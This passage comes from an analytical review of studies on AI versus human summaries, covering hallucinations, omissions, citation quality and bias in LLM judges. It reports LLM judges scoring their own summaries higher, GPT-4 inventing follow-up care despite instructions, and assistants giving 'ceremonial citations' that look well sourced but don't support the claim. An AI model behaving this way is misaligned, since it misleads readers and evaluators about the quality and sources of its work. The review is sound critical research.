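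More importantly, the software accepted a claim if either the source or a web page supported it. Liu and colleagues argue that checking against the source alone is unfair to people, who often add true background on purpose, whereas a model's additions are more often made up. This changes what the score measures, because a claim that only the web supports is true but not faithful to the source.

When the researchers repeated the check with the source alone, the human summaries still scored higher than the models' on four of the five collections, by about 0.06 each time. On the research papers, the human summaries scored lower, at 0.689, while all five models scored between 0.724 and 0.752. The human summaries of these papers were news articles for the general public, and journalists explain things that scientific papers leave unexplained.

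Whether such additions are a fault depends on the reader. Background will please someone who wants to understand a discovery, but not an ASIC employee who wants to know what a firm wrote in its submission. For most summaries at work, checking the summary against the source is the better test, because the reader will assume everything in it came from the document.

Web evidence could also have inflated the human scores in the main test. The news articles used as human summaries were themselves published, and the procedure as described does not exclude them from the search. If the software found the article it was checking, it would find support for every claim in it. This problem cannot explain the human lead on the four collections where human summaries also scored higher without web evidence.

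The absolute scores are not very reliable. GPT-5.4 scored between 0.75 and 0.79 in the source-only check, while the older GPT-5 scored 96% in Zhou and colleagues' study of conversations. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse. For conference talks, one cause is that the models were told to use the speaker's slides, but the software checked their claims against a transcript of the speech, so it could not confirm anything that appeared only on a slide. Both human and AI summaries could lose marks this way, so the gap between them is more informative than either score.

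### When LLMs do the judging

Liu and colleagues also used their five models as judges. The models chose the human summaries even more often than people had, with win rates of 0.70 to 0.95. On individual criteria, a model picked the same winner as most human raters in roughly 72% to 84% of pairs.

The researchers excluded each model's scores for its own summaries from these figures. Including them shifts the results in the models' favour. People's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on faithfulness shrinks from 0.49 to 0.26, and GPT-5.4 goes from level with people on coherence to slightly ahead. Claude was one of five judges, so to move the average by 0.23 it must have scored its own summaries about 1.15 points higher than the other four judges did (0.23 × 5), a big difference on a scale from 1 to 5.

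Other tests have found different biases. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and four LLM judges compare the results. AI wrote all the summaries, so the study cannot show whether people write better ones, but it isolates two factors that should not affect a judge's verdict.

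The first is length. When a judge chose a winner, it chose the longer summary 74% of the time, although the difference averaged only 13 or 14 words. After the models had to rewrite each summary until it was close to a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57% of the time.

The second is the order of presentation. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the summaries swapped the second time. Judges contradicted themselves by picking the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Choosing at random would produce this contradiction in 50% of pairs. Most judges favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. Zarei and colleagues reduced the inconsistency by 44% to 65% by letting judges declare a tie and making them assess each criterion before deciding. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they found no overall tendency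 for judges to prefer their own summaries, so this bias seems to vary with the model or the task.

An LLM judge may also favour AI writing in general. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine small LLMs choose between human and AI summaries of about 100 words, and the LLMs rarely chose the human one. Almost all of them preferred the AI summary most strongly when it shared few words and phrases with the human one. As the overlap grew, their choices depended more on the order in which the summaries were presented.

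The evidence from Fang and colleagues doesn't quite establish that this is a bias, as they call it. About half of the human summaries came from CNN/DailyMail, and human raters also score that dataset's reference summaries below LLM output. No people rated the pairs in this study, so some of the judges' choices may have been correct. The order effect is a clearer failure, since the order of two summaries cannot change which is better.

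How well LLM judges agree with experts also depends on the criterion. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two LLM judges with experts on 1,600 summaries. Agreement on fluency was negative, so the judges' fluency scores were no guide to the experts' opinion.

LLM judges can produce nearly opposite results. Fang and colleagues' judges hardly ever chose the human summary, while Liu and colleagues' judges chose it most of the time. A comparison of human and AI summaries is therefore weak evidence that either kind is better if it relies on one LLM judge, presents each pair in only one order and ignores length.

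### Headache specialists and council meetings

Two smaller studies used human writers who knew the work well. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each answered a clinical question, such as how to treat cluster headache, in 200 to 300 words with citations. Three LLMs answered the same questions using software that searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and condensed the abstracts it found. The specialists then evaluated the answers to every question except the one they had answered themselves, without being told who had written them. For correctness, completeness and conciseness, each answer began with 10 points and lost one for every flaw.

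| | Specialists | Sonnet (Anthropic) | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Llama 3.1 (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

The specialists' answers came first in 26 of 50 evaluations, about twice as often as they would have by chance with four candidates. None of their leads over Sonnet was statistically significant, although the lead in usefulness came close. With only ten questions, the study could easily have missed a moderate real difference, so the result doesn't show that Sonnet was as good as the specialists.

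The evaluators' comments describe differences that were not reflected in the points. They valued answers that helped a clinician interpret the evidence, and criticised text that listed facts or stayed too close to the abstracts. The models had only abstracts to work from, whereas the specialists had an average of about 22 years of medical experience. Blinding was again imperfect, as evaluators picked out the human answer 64% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. One correctly identified the specialist's answer but thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dose ranges.

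These answers drew on many papers, so the study compares literature reviews more than summaries of a single text. The models' answers also date from early 2025.

For *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025), the journalist Hilke Schellmann and her team tested a more ordinary task, summarising local government meetings in three American communities. They gave transcripts and minutes to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Pro, and asked for summaries of about 200 and 500 words. They used three prompts for each length and ran every prompt five times.

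At 200 words, every tool except Gemini wrote better summaries than people did. The AI summaries contained more facts and almost no hallucinations. The simplest prompt, which just asked for a short summary, gave the most accurate results. At 500 words, the AI summaries had only about half of the facts in the human ones, and more hallucinations than the short AI summaries.

The figure of one half depends on CJR's standard, which was the set of facts its own team had chosen to include. Two reporters who each wrote 500 words about the same three-hour meeting would also choose somewhat different facts, and there was no second human summary to show how different. The team was also comparing the tools with its own work, which could have biased the result. But the result is hard to dismiss entirely, because the same team found the short AI summaries better than its own.

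### Why the studies disagree

Instruct Davinci, an early LLM, tied with freelance writers in 2023, while GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, lost to crowd workers in 2026. Progress in AI cannot explain this pattern, so the tests must have differed.

| Study | Source | Human writers | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | News, dialogue, code | Authors of existing texts | Graduate students | Models ahead |
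| Zhang and colleagues | News articles | Freelancers | Mostly other freelancers | Tie |
| Van Veen and colleagues | Short medical texts | Doctors and other experts | Doctors | Model level or ahead in 81% of cases |
| Liu and colleagues | Novels, papers, news, talks, laws | Authors of existing texts, and crowd workers | Selected crowd workers | People ahead |
| Lozano and colleagues | Medical literature | Headache specialists | The same specialists | People ahead of two models, unclear for Sonnet |
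| CJR | Council meetings | Schellmann's team | The same team | Most tools ahead at 200 words, people ahead at 500 |

Length probably matters most, because a longer source gives the writer more chances to select the wrong material. Models did best on short medical texts, news articles and 200-word summaries. Liu and colleagues split the research papers into three groups by length and had the LLM judges score each group. Human summaries led on informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest papers and 0.54 for the longest. Their lead on faithfulness grew from 0.26 to 0.57, and the models' small advantage in coherence disappeared.

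Summary length has a separate effect. A 50-word summary has room for little more than the main event, and most competent writers will agree on what that is. The writer of a 500-word summary must also choose among many secondary points, and knowing the reader helps with that choice.

The effort put into the human summaries matters too. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a freelancer needed 12 to 15 minutes per article, while Schellmann's team spent three to four hours on each summary. Both count as human summaries, but they are very different standards, and a busy office worker may be closer to the freelancer.

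Expert raters can notice more. A headache specialist will notice when a summary omits a standard trial it should cite, but a student comparing two fluent paragraphs will not. Separate questions about content probably help other raters notice more too, by making them look for what is missing.

The first premise is therefore too general. It is well supported for long or specialised sources when the human writer is careful and has enough time. For short summaries of short texts, the evidence puts humans and models closer to a tie, and sometimes favours the model. Even for long sources, the support comes from Liu and colleagues' tests of models between March and May 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since, and the human lead of half a point or less on a 5-point scale could close quickly.

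## False statements in AI summaries

In the 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues, human summaries scored up to half a point higher than AI ones on faithfulness. An average like this doesn't show whether the weaker summaries had many small errors or a few dangerous inventions, or how often a reader would come across one.

### Contradictions, inventions and true additions

The payroll memo gives 20 June as the deadline for entering bank details. A summary that puts the deadline at 30 June contradicts the memo. Another might add that the staff union has approved the new system. The memo never mentions the union, so it neither contradicts nor supports this statement, which is false if the union has objected. A third summary might place the supplier's offices in "Leeds, West Yorkshire", which also goes beyond the memo but is true.

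All three fail a strict test of faithfulness, although hardly anyone would object to the third. They also take different amounts of work to check. A reader can catch the wrong deadline just by finding the line about bank details. To confirm that the memo doesn't mention the union, the reader has to read all of it, and then ask someone else whether the claim about the union is true.

An AI summary can also mislead by adding true information that isn't in the source. If a summary of a firm's submission mentions a fine that the submission left out, an official who reads only the summary will think the firm mentioned it.

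### One hundred emergency visits

Doctors counted contradictions and unsupported statements separately in Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. The study used notes from 100 adult emergency department visits at the University of California, San Francisco, that ended in discharge. GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo each turned the doctor's note, typically about 800 words long, into a discharge summary. The prompt told them not to include anything that wasn't in the note. Two trainee emergency doctors reviewed each summary independently, and a senior doctor settled any disagreement they could not resolve.

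| Share of summaries with | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that contradicts the note | 36% | 10% |
| A statement with no basis in the note | 64% | 42% |
| A relevant fact left out | 50% | 47% |
| No error of any kind | 10% | 33% |

Williams and colleagues call the first kind of error an inaccuracy and the second a hallucination. Under the broader definition, which counts both as hallucinations, between 42% and 52% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one, depending on how many had both kinds of error.

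These figures count a whole summary as wrong if it contains even one error. In their comments, the reviewers listed 48 unsupported statements and 10 contradictions across GPT-4's 100 summaries. A typical summary was 235 words long, so GPT-4 made roughly one error every 400 words.

Contradictions were most common in the section on the plan for the patient, and most of the unsupported statements were either there or in the section for other events. GPT-4 invented follow-up with specialists 11 times and warnings about when to return to hospital 7 times. In another 15 unsupported statements, it filled in blanks that the hospital's privacy software had left when removing identifying details from the notes. Omissions were mainly in the findings of the physical examination, so a doctor short of time would have to check each section for a different kind of error.

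A senior doctor scored each of GPT-4's errors for the harm it could do, from 0 for none to 7 for possible death. The average was 0.57, though only one doctor assigned the scores. Contradictions averaged 0.70 and unsupported statements 0.42, but one unsupported statement scored 6. That summary said the patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the actual diagnosis was a migraine.

Some of the other inventions are hard to classify. The advice about when to return often suited the patient's condition, and the doctor may well have given it aloud without writing it down. When Williams and colleagues excluded the filled blanks and the invented follow-up and return advice, the share of error-free GPT-4 summaries rose from 33% to 47%. The higher figure is probably too generous, because a family doctor who reads that a patient is to see a rheumatologist may assume that somebody has arranged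 it.

The 42% is probably too high for ordinary use, because a hospital summarising its own records would not blank out parts of them first. The study also included no summaries written by doctors, so we can't tell from it whether doctors would have made fewer errors. Van Veen and colleagues, using shorter sources, found that human experts invented information more often than GPT-4 did.

### How a model comes to write something false

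An LLM chooses each word using both the source and patterns it learned in training, and the finished sentence doesn't show which of them a word came from.

Suppose a hospital note ends with the patient going home and doesn't name anyone for the patient to see afterward. A model summarizing the note has written "The patient should follow up with". In discharge summaries, the next words are very often "their primary care physician", so they get a high probability and the software adds them, even though the note contains no such arrangement.

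This is gap-filling, and the blanks in the hospital's notes are close to an experiment on it. Privacy software had removed a piece of information, and GPT-4 filled in something plausible, such as "headache", although the prompt forbade additions. A proper experiment would also have had GPT-4 summarize the same notes with the missing information restored, then compared the two sets of summaries.

Training can also make guessing more likely. OpenAI researchers have argued that the usual tests reward guessing, because a guess sometimes earns a point and answering "I don't know" never does. A model that has learned to do well on such tests will tend to guess rather than admit that it is uncertain.

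A second cause is that what the model learned in training can override the source. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, point out that training data end at some date, so a model's stored knowledge of recent events may be missing or wrong. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, gives several examples. When journalists asked in late May 2025 who the Pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one answer, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer.

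An out-of-date web page could also have caused that mistake. A better example is an answer in which Gemini treated Donald Trump's re-election as something that might still happen, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. One would expect this error if Gemini had relied on older patterns from its training instead of the page.

The third cause is combining details that belong to different people, dates or documents. A Ukrainian minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, called her country's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair". ChatGPT attributed the words to President Zelensky, although the article it cited named the right speaker. One of GPT-4's hospital summaries described a patient as a former smoker, but according to the note the patient was a former drinker who had never smoked. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found that assistants often combined articles published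 at different times, which confuses their accounts of developing stories.

These causes are hard to separate. Zelensky's name was probably far more common than Svyrydenko's in ChatGPT's training data, so the misattributed quotation could be due to training as much as to a mix-up. One test would be to replace a well-known name in a source with an invented one. If the summary still used the well-known name, the model couldn't have taken it from the source.

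The evidence is cleaner for a fourth cause, bad examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that the model they tested wrote less faithful summaries when they showed it five XSum reference summaries. Only the prompt had changed, so the examples must have caused the drop. An office that shows a model its own past summaries as a guide to style could have the same problem if its staff habitually add facts they know that aren't in the source.

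### Errors per sentence and per summary

In a study in npj Digital Medicine, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from clinical notes written by LLMs. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences. The 42% from San Francisco looks almost thirty times as high.

Most of the difference comes from the unit of measurement. If 1.47% of sentences are wrong and the errors fall independently, a 20-sentence note has about a 26% chance of containing at least one. That is still lower than 42%, but the two studies also used different sources, prompts and definitions, so it would be rash to conclude much from the remaining gap.

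The same arithmetic applies to the high faithfulness scores that developers often quote. GPT-5 scored 96.4% in Zhou and colleagues' study of conversations. At that rate, a summary with 20 claims has a slightly better than even chance of containing at least one that the source doesn't support. Errors tend to cluster in the same summaries, so fewer summaries are affected than this calculation implies, but each affected summary has more errors.

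The best-known benchmark for tracking models over time is Vectara's hallucination leaderboard. Each model summarises the same set of articles, which the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Vectara has since replaced the benchmark with a harder one, meant to test even models as strong as GPT-5 and to resemble the complicated documents that businesses work with. Hallucination rates from the old and new versions aren't comparable, since a model could have a higher rate on the new one simply because the articles are harder. Like other measures of faithfulness, the benchmark doesn't measure omissions.

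### Assistants that search for their own sources

Everything so far assumes that somebody gives the model a document. AI assistants that answer questions about the news usually search the web, put some of the pages they find into the prompt, and write an answer with links. They can also go wrong by choosing a bad page or by linking a claim to a page that doesn't contain it.

In the study by the EBU and BBC, Copilot told a BBC journalist who had asked about bird flu that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The model may have summarised the article faithfully, but the information was almost 20 years out of date. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports, and Perplexity presented a satirical column as fact. Some links led to pages that had never existed. A Columbia University study reported by Fortune (2025) also found invented links,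 along with citations of copied articles instead of the originals.

For the study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

The 45% figure includes answers with poor links, too little context or opinion presented as fact, so it overstates the share of answers that were false. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%. Significant problems with accuracy, the closest thing to false statements, affected 20% of answers. Of the answers with direct quotations, 12% had a significant error in a quotation. Perplexity, for example, attributed invented words to Birmingham City Council in an answer about a refuse collectors' strike.

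The assistants differed much more in sourcing than in accuracy. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. All four had significant accuracy problems in between 18% and 22% of their answers. An assistant can evidently be worse than others at showing where its facts came from without getting more of them wrong.

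The test itself may have raised Gemini's figure. The journalists began each question with a request to use their own organisation's material where possible, and Gemini often responded with phrases like "according to CBC News" without linking to anything by CBC. Users who don't make this request would presumably see fewer of these unlinked attributions.

The rate of significant problems varied widely by question. Excluding problems with sourcing, journalists found them in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 47% of answers about the death toll of the earthquake in Myanmar, and 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. Thirty questions can't represent everything people ask about the news, and the overall rate would have been lower with more questions like the one about the World Cup.

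The raters also had a stake in the result. They worked for broadcasters whose articles the assistants were using, and the EBU wants regulators to act. This doesn't cast doubt on clear errors, such as describing a dead Pope as alive, but it might have affected where the raters drew the line between a minor problem and a significant one. The study also included no journalists answering the same questions under the same conditions, so it has no human rate to compare with the 20%.

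The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Coverage of its campaign the following summer, such as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still used the October 2025 figures.

### One in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are short AI-written answers that Google places above its search results, with links to sources. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got an overview for 7,583 of them. Software split the overviews into individual claims, and a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared 98,020 claims with the text of the cited pages.

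| The cited pages | Example of a claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| State it directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Support it loosely | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10.30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Disagree with each other | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film | 1.4% |
| Contradict it | Artemis II orbits the Moon | 2.7% |
| Don't mention it | Tickets for Coachella 2026 are on AXS | 7.0% |

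The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims, or about one in nine, that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. The claim about Artemis II is wrong because, according to the cited pages, the spacecraft loops around the Moon without going into orbit. But the Coachella claim may well be true. The study measured whether claims were supported, so the 11.0% isn't the share that are false.

Only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim. The average overview had about 13 claims, so if each claim had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, about 22% of overviews would have been fully supported. The unsupported claims were therefore concentrated in certain overviews, including 64 in which no claim had support.

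The study's method accounts for some of the 11%. The researchers did not collect the text of pages on social media and video sites, although Google often cites them. About 60% of the claims that the pages contradicted or didn't mention were in overviews that cited at least one such site. If the missing pages supported all of those claims, which is very unlikely, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather claims were also hard to check, because an overview might give the right temperature but the cited page could show a different one by the time the researchers saved it. In the climate category, which was mostly weather, only 48% of claims had support, compared with nearly 95% in health.

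Two people checked 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 98, which suggests that the judge read the saved text accurately. But the checkers used the same saved text, so their agreement can't be used to estimate how often a missing or updated page caused the problem.

Citing more credible sources might not reduce the number of unsupported claims. The sites that the overviews cited were already more credible, on average, than the ordinary search results on the same page, and the credibility of an overview's sources had almost no relation to how well they supported its claims (a correlation of about 0.05). Most of the unsupported claims must therefore arise when the model writes the answer or when the software attaches links to it, rather than from Google's choice of sites.

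The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that the AI company Oumi, working with the New York Times, tested the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews with 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. The overviews were right 85% of the time when they ran on Gemini 2 and 91% of the time on Gemini 3.

Google's AI Overviews were correct more often with Gemini 3 than with Gemini 2, but the linked pages fully supported the correct answers less often. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the links did not fully support 37% of the correct answers from Gemini 2 and 56% of those from Gemini 3. Combined with the accuracy rates, these figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

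Google told The Deep View that the benchmark was known to be full of errors, that its questions were unlike real searches, and that one AI had graded another. The objection about the questions is fair, and it limits how far the 91% applies to ordinary use. The other two are less persuasive against the trend, because a faulty answer key or grader would have affected both versions of Gemini. Answer length might matter more. If Gemini 3 wrote longer overviews, each would have contained more claims that could lack support.

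Press reports multiplied the error rate by Google's traffic. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* started from 5 trillion searches a year and concluded that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. The calculation gives about 50 million, but only if every search produces an overview. Xu and colleagues got one for 13.7% of their searches, which would lower the figure to around 7 million. This estimate is more sensible but still rough, since it assumes that trending searches and SimpleQA questions are typical.

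### Whether newer models and citations have helped

Newer models make fewer false statements, but the gains are uneven. In the hospital study, GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5-turbo at reporting what the note contained, but only somewhat better at not adding information that wasn't there. When summarizing conversations, GPT-5 was hardly more faithful than GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model.

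The BBC's own results allow a rough comparison of news answers over six months. Significant problems of any kind fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, which is too large a drop to put down to luck. Significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily be luck with samples of this size. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, and its accuracy didn't improve. Gemini's accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%. The BBC used paid or business versions of some assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, so the comparison may understate the progress.

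Assistants now hardly ever decline to answer, so they also answer questions for which they have found nothing useful. In tests by the EBU and BBC, they refused 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that chatbots' non-response rate in its tests fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, and it blamed this for a rise in false answers.

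Instructions alone are a weak remedy for false statements. GPT-4 added information to four in ten hospital summaries despite being explicitly told not to. Jaaouine and King tested seven prompts with six LLMs on the abstracts of eight papers about yeast, producing 336 summaries. Repeating one or two sentences of the abstract in the prompt, even randomly chosen ones, made the summaries share more words with the abstract. This is mildly encouraging, but the study did not count false statements, so it is far from showing that repetition prevents hallucinations.

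Citations have the most promise because they let a reader check a claim without reading everything, but only if the link leads to a page that contains the claim. In the EBU and BBC study, 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. Perplexity had the opposite fault in an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, which listed nine articles by the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three. One of the other six was about an outbreak of mumps in 2012. Yle's journalists called such references "ceremonial citations". They make an answer look well researched, but a reader may have to read the whole page to find that the claim isn't there.

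## Important facts left out

Citations can help readers check the claims in a summary, but not find the facts it leaves out. In most of the hospital studies that counted both, missing facts were more common than invented ones. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected written comments from ten doctors at the University of California, San Diego, on 147 AI summaries of patients' notes. The comments mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other errors 5 times. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) also names missing details as the main concern in a study of 384 hospital discharges.

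### When leaving something out is an error

Every summary leaves out most of its source, so a missing fact is an error only if the reader needed it for the summary's purpose. A summary of the payroll memo for managers needs to include the 25 June deadline for approving overtime claims, but a summary for all staff could reasonably leave it out, because the deadline doesn't matter to staff who don't manage anyone.

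The doctors in San Diego complained that summaries left out details they needed and included ones they didn't. One wanted a summary to mention that the patient was "getting worked up for a renal transplant", which one of the notes had recorded. Another was interested in a patient's colonoscopy and didn't need a list of problems that included bunions and chickenpox, although a doctor seeing the same patient about foot pain would have wanted to know about the bunions.

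Two experts can disagree about whether a fact is missing because they have different readers in mind, and specifying who the summary is for settles this kind of disagreement. Six of the ten doctors worked in emergency medicine and four in primary care, and Kahl and colleagues think these groups look for different things in a record.

Some disagreements remain even when the reader and the purpose are the same. Lin and colleagues asked two board-certified clinicians to judge 250 sentences from the records of 25 hospital stays. Their program, OmitEHR, had flagged each sentence as important and missing from an AI summary of the stay. Working from the same records and summaries, both clinicians confirmed 71 of the sentences as meaningful omissions and both rejected 109, but they disagreed about the other 70. In total, one clinician confirmed 117 omissions and the other confirmed 95.

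A disputed sentence can reasonably be tested by asking whether someone who lacked the fact would act differently. MED-OMIT, an earlier method that Lin and colleagues describe, applies a version of this test by weighting each missing fact by its effect on a simulated diagnosis. If one expert can name a treatment that the fact would have changed, it hardly matters that the other would have left it out. If neither can, the omission was probably defensible. The test works less well for facts that matter only later, such as an allergy to a drug that nobody is yet thinking of prescribing.

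The clinicians did not have to name such a decision, so a range is the fairest way to report the result. On average, both clinicians confirmed 2.8 omissions per AI summary, and at least one clinician confirmed 5.6.

### Nothing to look up

A summary usually gives no sign that something has been left out, as with the passage on page 4 in the ASIC trial. Regular readers of discharge summaries will notice if the patient's medicines are missing, because they expect to see them. Few would expect tests for a kidney transplant, so they would not notice if those were left out. If a summary drops a qualifier, however, it leaves a claim that the reader can check.

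Finding every omission requires reading the whole source, which can be too expensive even for researchers. The hospital records in the OmitEHR study averaged about 580 sentences, and Lin and colleagues could not afford to have clinicians search them all for omissions. So they know how many of the sentences the program flagged were real omissions, but not how many omissions it missed.

Simple ratings can hide omissions that readers notice. Some of the San Diego doctors rated a summary as good and then described its faults in the comments. The doctors could mention only what they happened to know or find in the notes, so the 46 reports are probably an undercount.

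### Records cut to fit

Summaries leave out some facts because the model never receives them. The San Diego tool, which the software company Epic Systems had built into the hospital's record system, could handle only 8,192 tokens for the notes and summary combined. Comments about technical limits, mostly this one, came up 27 times, and one doctor got a summary of only two notes. The tool ran on the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023. Kahl and colleagues note that GPT-5.1 can take 400,000 tokens, so hospitals no longer need to cut records so severely, although longer inputs still cost more and take longer to process.

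A tool may also leave out most of the record by design. *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), an article by the health technology company Yesil Science, describes a preprint in which Bodanki and colleagues evaluated Epic's "IP Insights" at seven hospitals. The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters and used an average of 5.8% of the available notes, which the article calls cherry-picking.

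The 5.8% figure doesn't show whether the other 94% of the notes contained anything a doctor needed. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes a product called Inpatient Insights, probably the same tool, that analyses recent patient data and highlights important updates. A tool with this purpose should skip most of the older notes. Hospital notes also repeat each other, often word for word. Someone would have to read a sample of the unused notes to find out whether they contained anything a doctor needed.

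Bodanki and colleagues also compared 385 pairs of summaries in which the tool had generated the second to replace the first. Only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Unless the record had changed in between, most pairs differed in what they included or claimed about the same record. A doctor who generates only one summary cannot know what a second would have added.

An automatic checker also flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims in 671 of the tool's summaries as hallucinations, or about seven per summary. Doctors agreed with the checker on 97% of the claims in a small sample, but because it flagged so few claims overall, even a 3% error rate could account for a good part of those flagged. Just under half of the clinicians who answered a survey felt comfortable relying on the summaries with little verification.

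### Readers the model knows nothing about

Giving the model the whole record does not prevent omissions. The San Diego model had the note about the kidney transplant and still left it out.

One likely reason for the omissions is that the prompts did not specify who would read the summary. Epic's tool used the same prompt for emergency doctors and family doctors, and Kahl and colleagues think this caused some of the omissions. The tool in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, the Dutch hospital study, also used a single prompt for 16 departments. That prompt included an instruction to omit routine details, but a detail that is routine in orthopaedics may not be in obstetrics. A doctor may also know that the colleague they are writing to is worried about the patient's kidneys. The model cannot infer this if it is in neither the prompt nor the record.

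AI summaries can be more complete than human ones when someone has worked out what the reader needs. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), two emergency doctors in Seoul identified the sources for six parts of a discharge note: medical history, reason for the visit, tests ordered, results, specialist consultations and future plans. They also chose 592 past cases to train a small model. Three other doctors rated its drafts for 50 new cases without knowing who had written them. The drafts averaged 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.03 for notes that six emergency doctors had written by hand.

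The raters saw each draft six times, once alongside each doctor's note, so they may have started to recognise it. The study also didn't test the same model without the extra training, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the doctors' choices. But it shows that a small model can be thorough on a narrow task.

### Beginnings and endings

LLMs may also favour some parts of a source because of where they are. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, looked for this position bias in summaries of 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews. They divided each source into three equal parts and used software to score how similar in meaning the summary was to each part. They then calculated:

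**Bias towards the beginning** = summaries whose similarity to the first third exceeds their similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05 ÷ all summaries

The result was between 4.0% and 7.6%, depending on the model and the type of source. This is a modest bias, and all four models were small or old, the best known being GPT-3.5. It may not be a fault, because people often put their main point first, and a good summary of such a source should resemble its beginning. Without human summaries of the same sources, we can't tell how much of the imbalance the models caused.

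Neglecting the ending would matter for a review that opens with praise and ends by reporting that the product broke. One remedy worked well for Alessa and colleagues: they had the model summarise each third of the text separately, at about equal length, and joined the summaries. This guarantees the ending some space, but it gives a dull third as much room as an important one.

*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written Wikipedia plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries of the same books by nine LLMs. Another LLM matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described, and a chapter with no matching sentence counted as skipped. The table gives the results for people and four of the models. In the last column, 0 is the start of the novel and 1 is the end.

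| Writer | Average length in tokens | Chapters skipped | Average position of the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia contributors | 990 | 22% | 0.54 |
| GPT 5.4 | 1,187 | 17% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 696 | 24% | 0.57 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1,257 | 35% | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9b) | 591 | 45% | 0.54 |

GPT 5.4 skipped fewer chapters than people did. But its summaries were longer, and each sentence covered more chapters on average, so it mentioned more of the book in less detail. Gemini skipped about as many chapters as people did, though its summaries were much shorter. The smaller models left out far more.

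These figures probably understate how well the models cover a book they have been given. Each model wrote four summaries of every novel, two of them from only the title and author. Across all nine models, summaries skipped 27% of chapters when the prompt included the novel and 42% when it didn't.

Giving the models the text made them focus more on the ending, though. People spread their attention fairly evenly over a novel, while most of the models concentrated on its last part. Alessa and colleagues found the opposite for reviews and interviews, so position bias evidently depends on the model and the kind of text. Extra space for the ending may suit a plot summary, but it may be less useful for a long report that ends with appendices.

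Hicke and colleagues also examined the smallest Qwen 3.5 model for a cause. When an LLM generates a word, it gives numerical weights, called attention, to the text that came before. For *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, the summary sentence described the chapter with the most weight in 86% or 95% of cases, depending on the prompt. For *Rookwood*, which has 51, it did so in 25% or 33%. Part of the drop occurs because a longer book has more wrong chapters to choose from. The rest may be because the model has more trouble finding the right passage in a long text, but the test covered only four novels.

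### Less space for complicated patients

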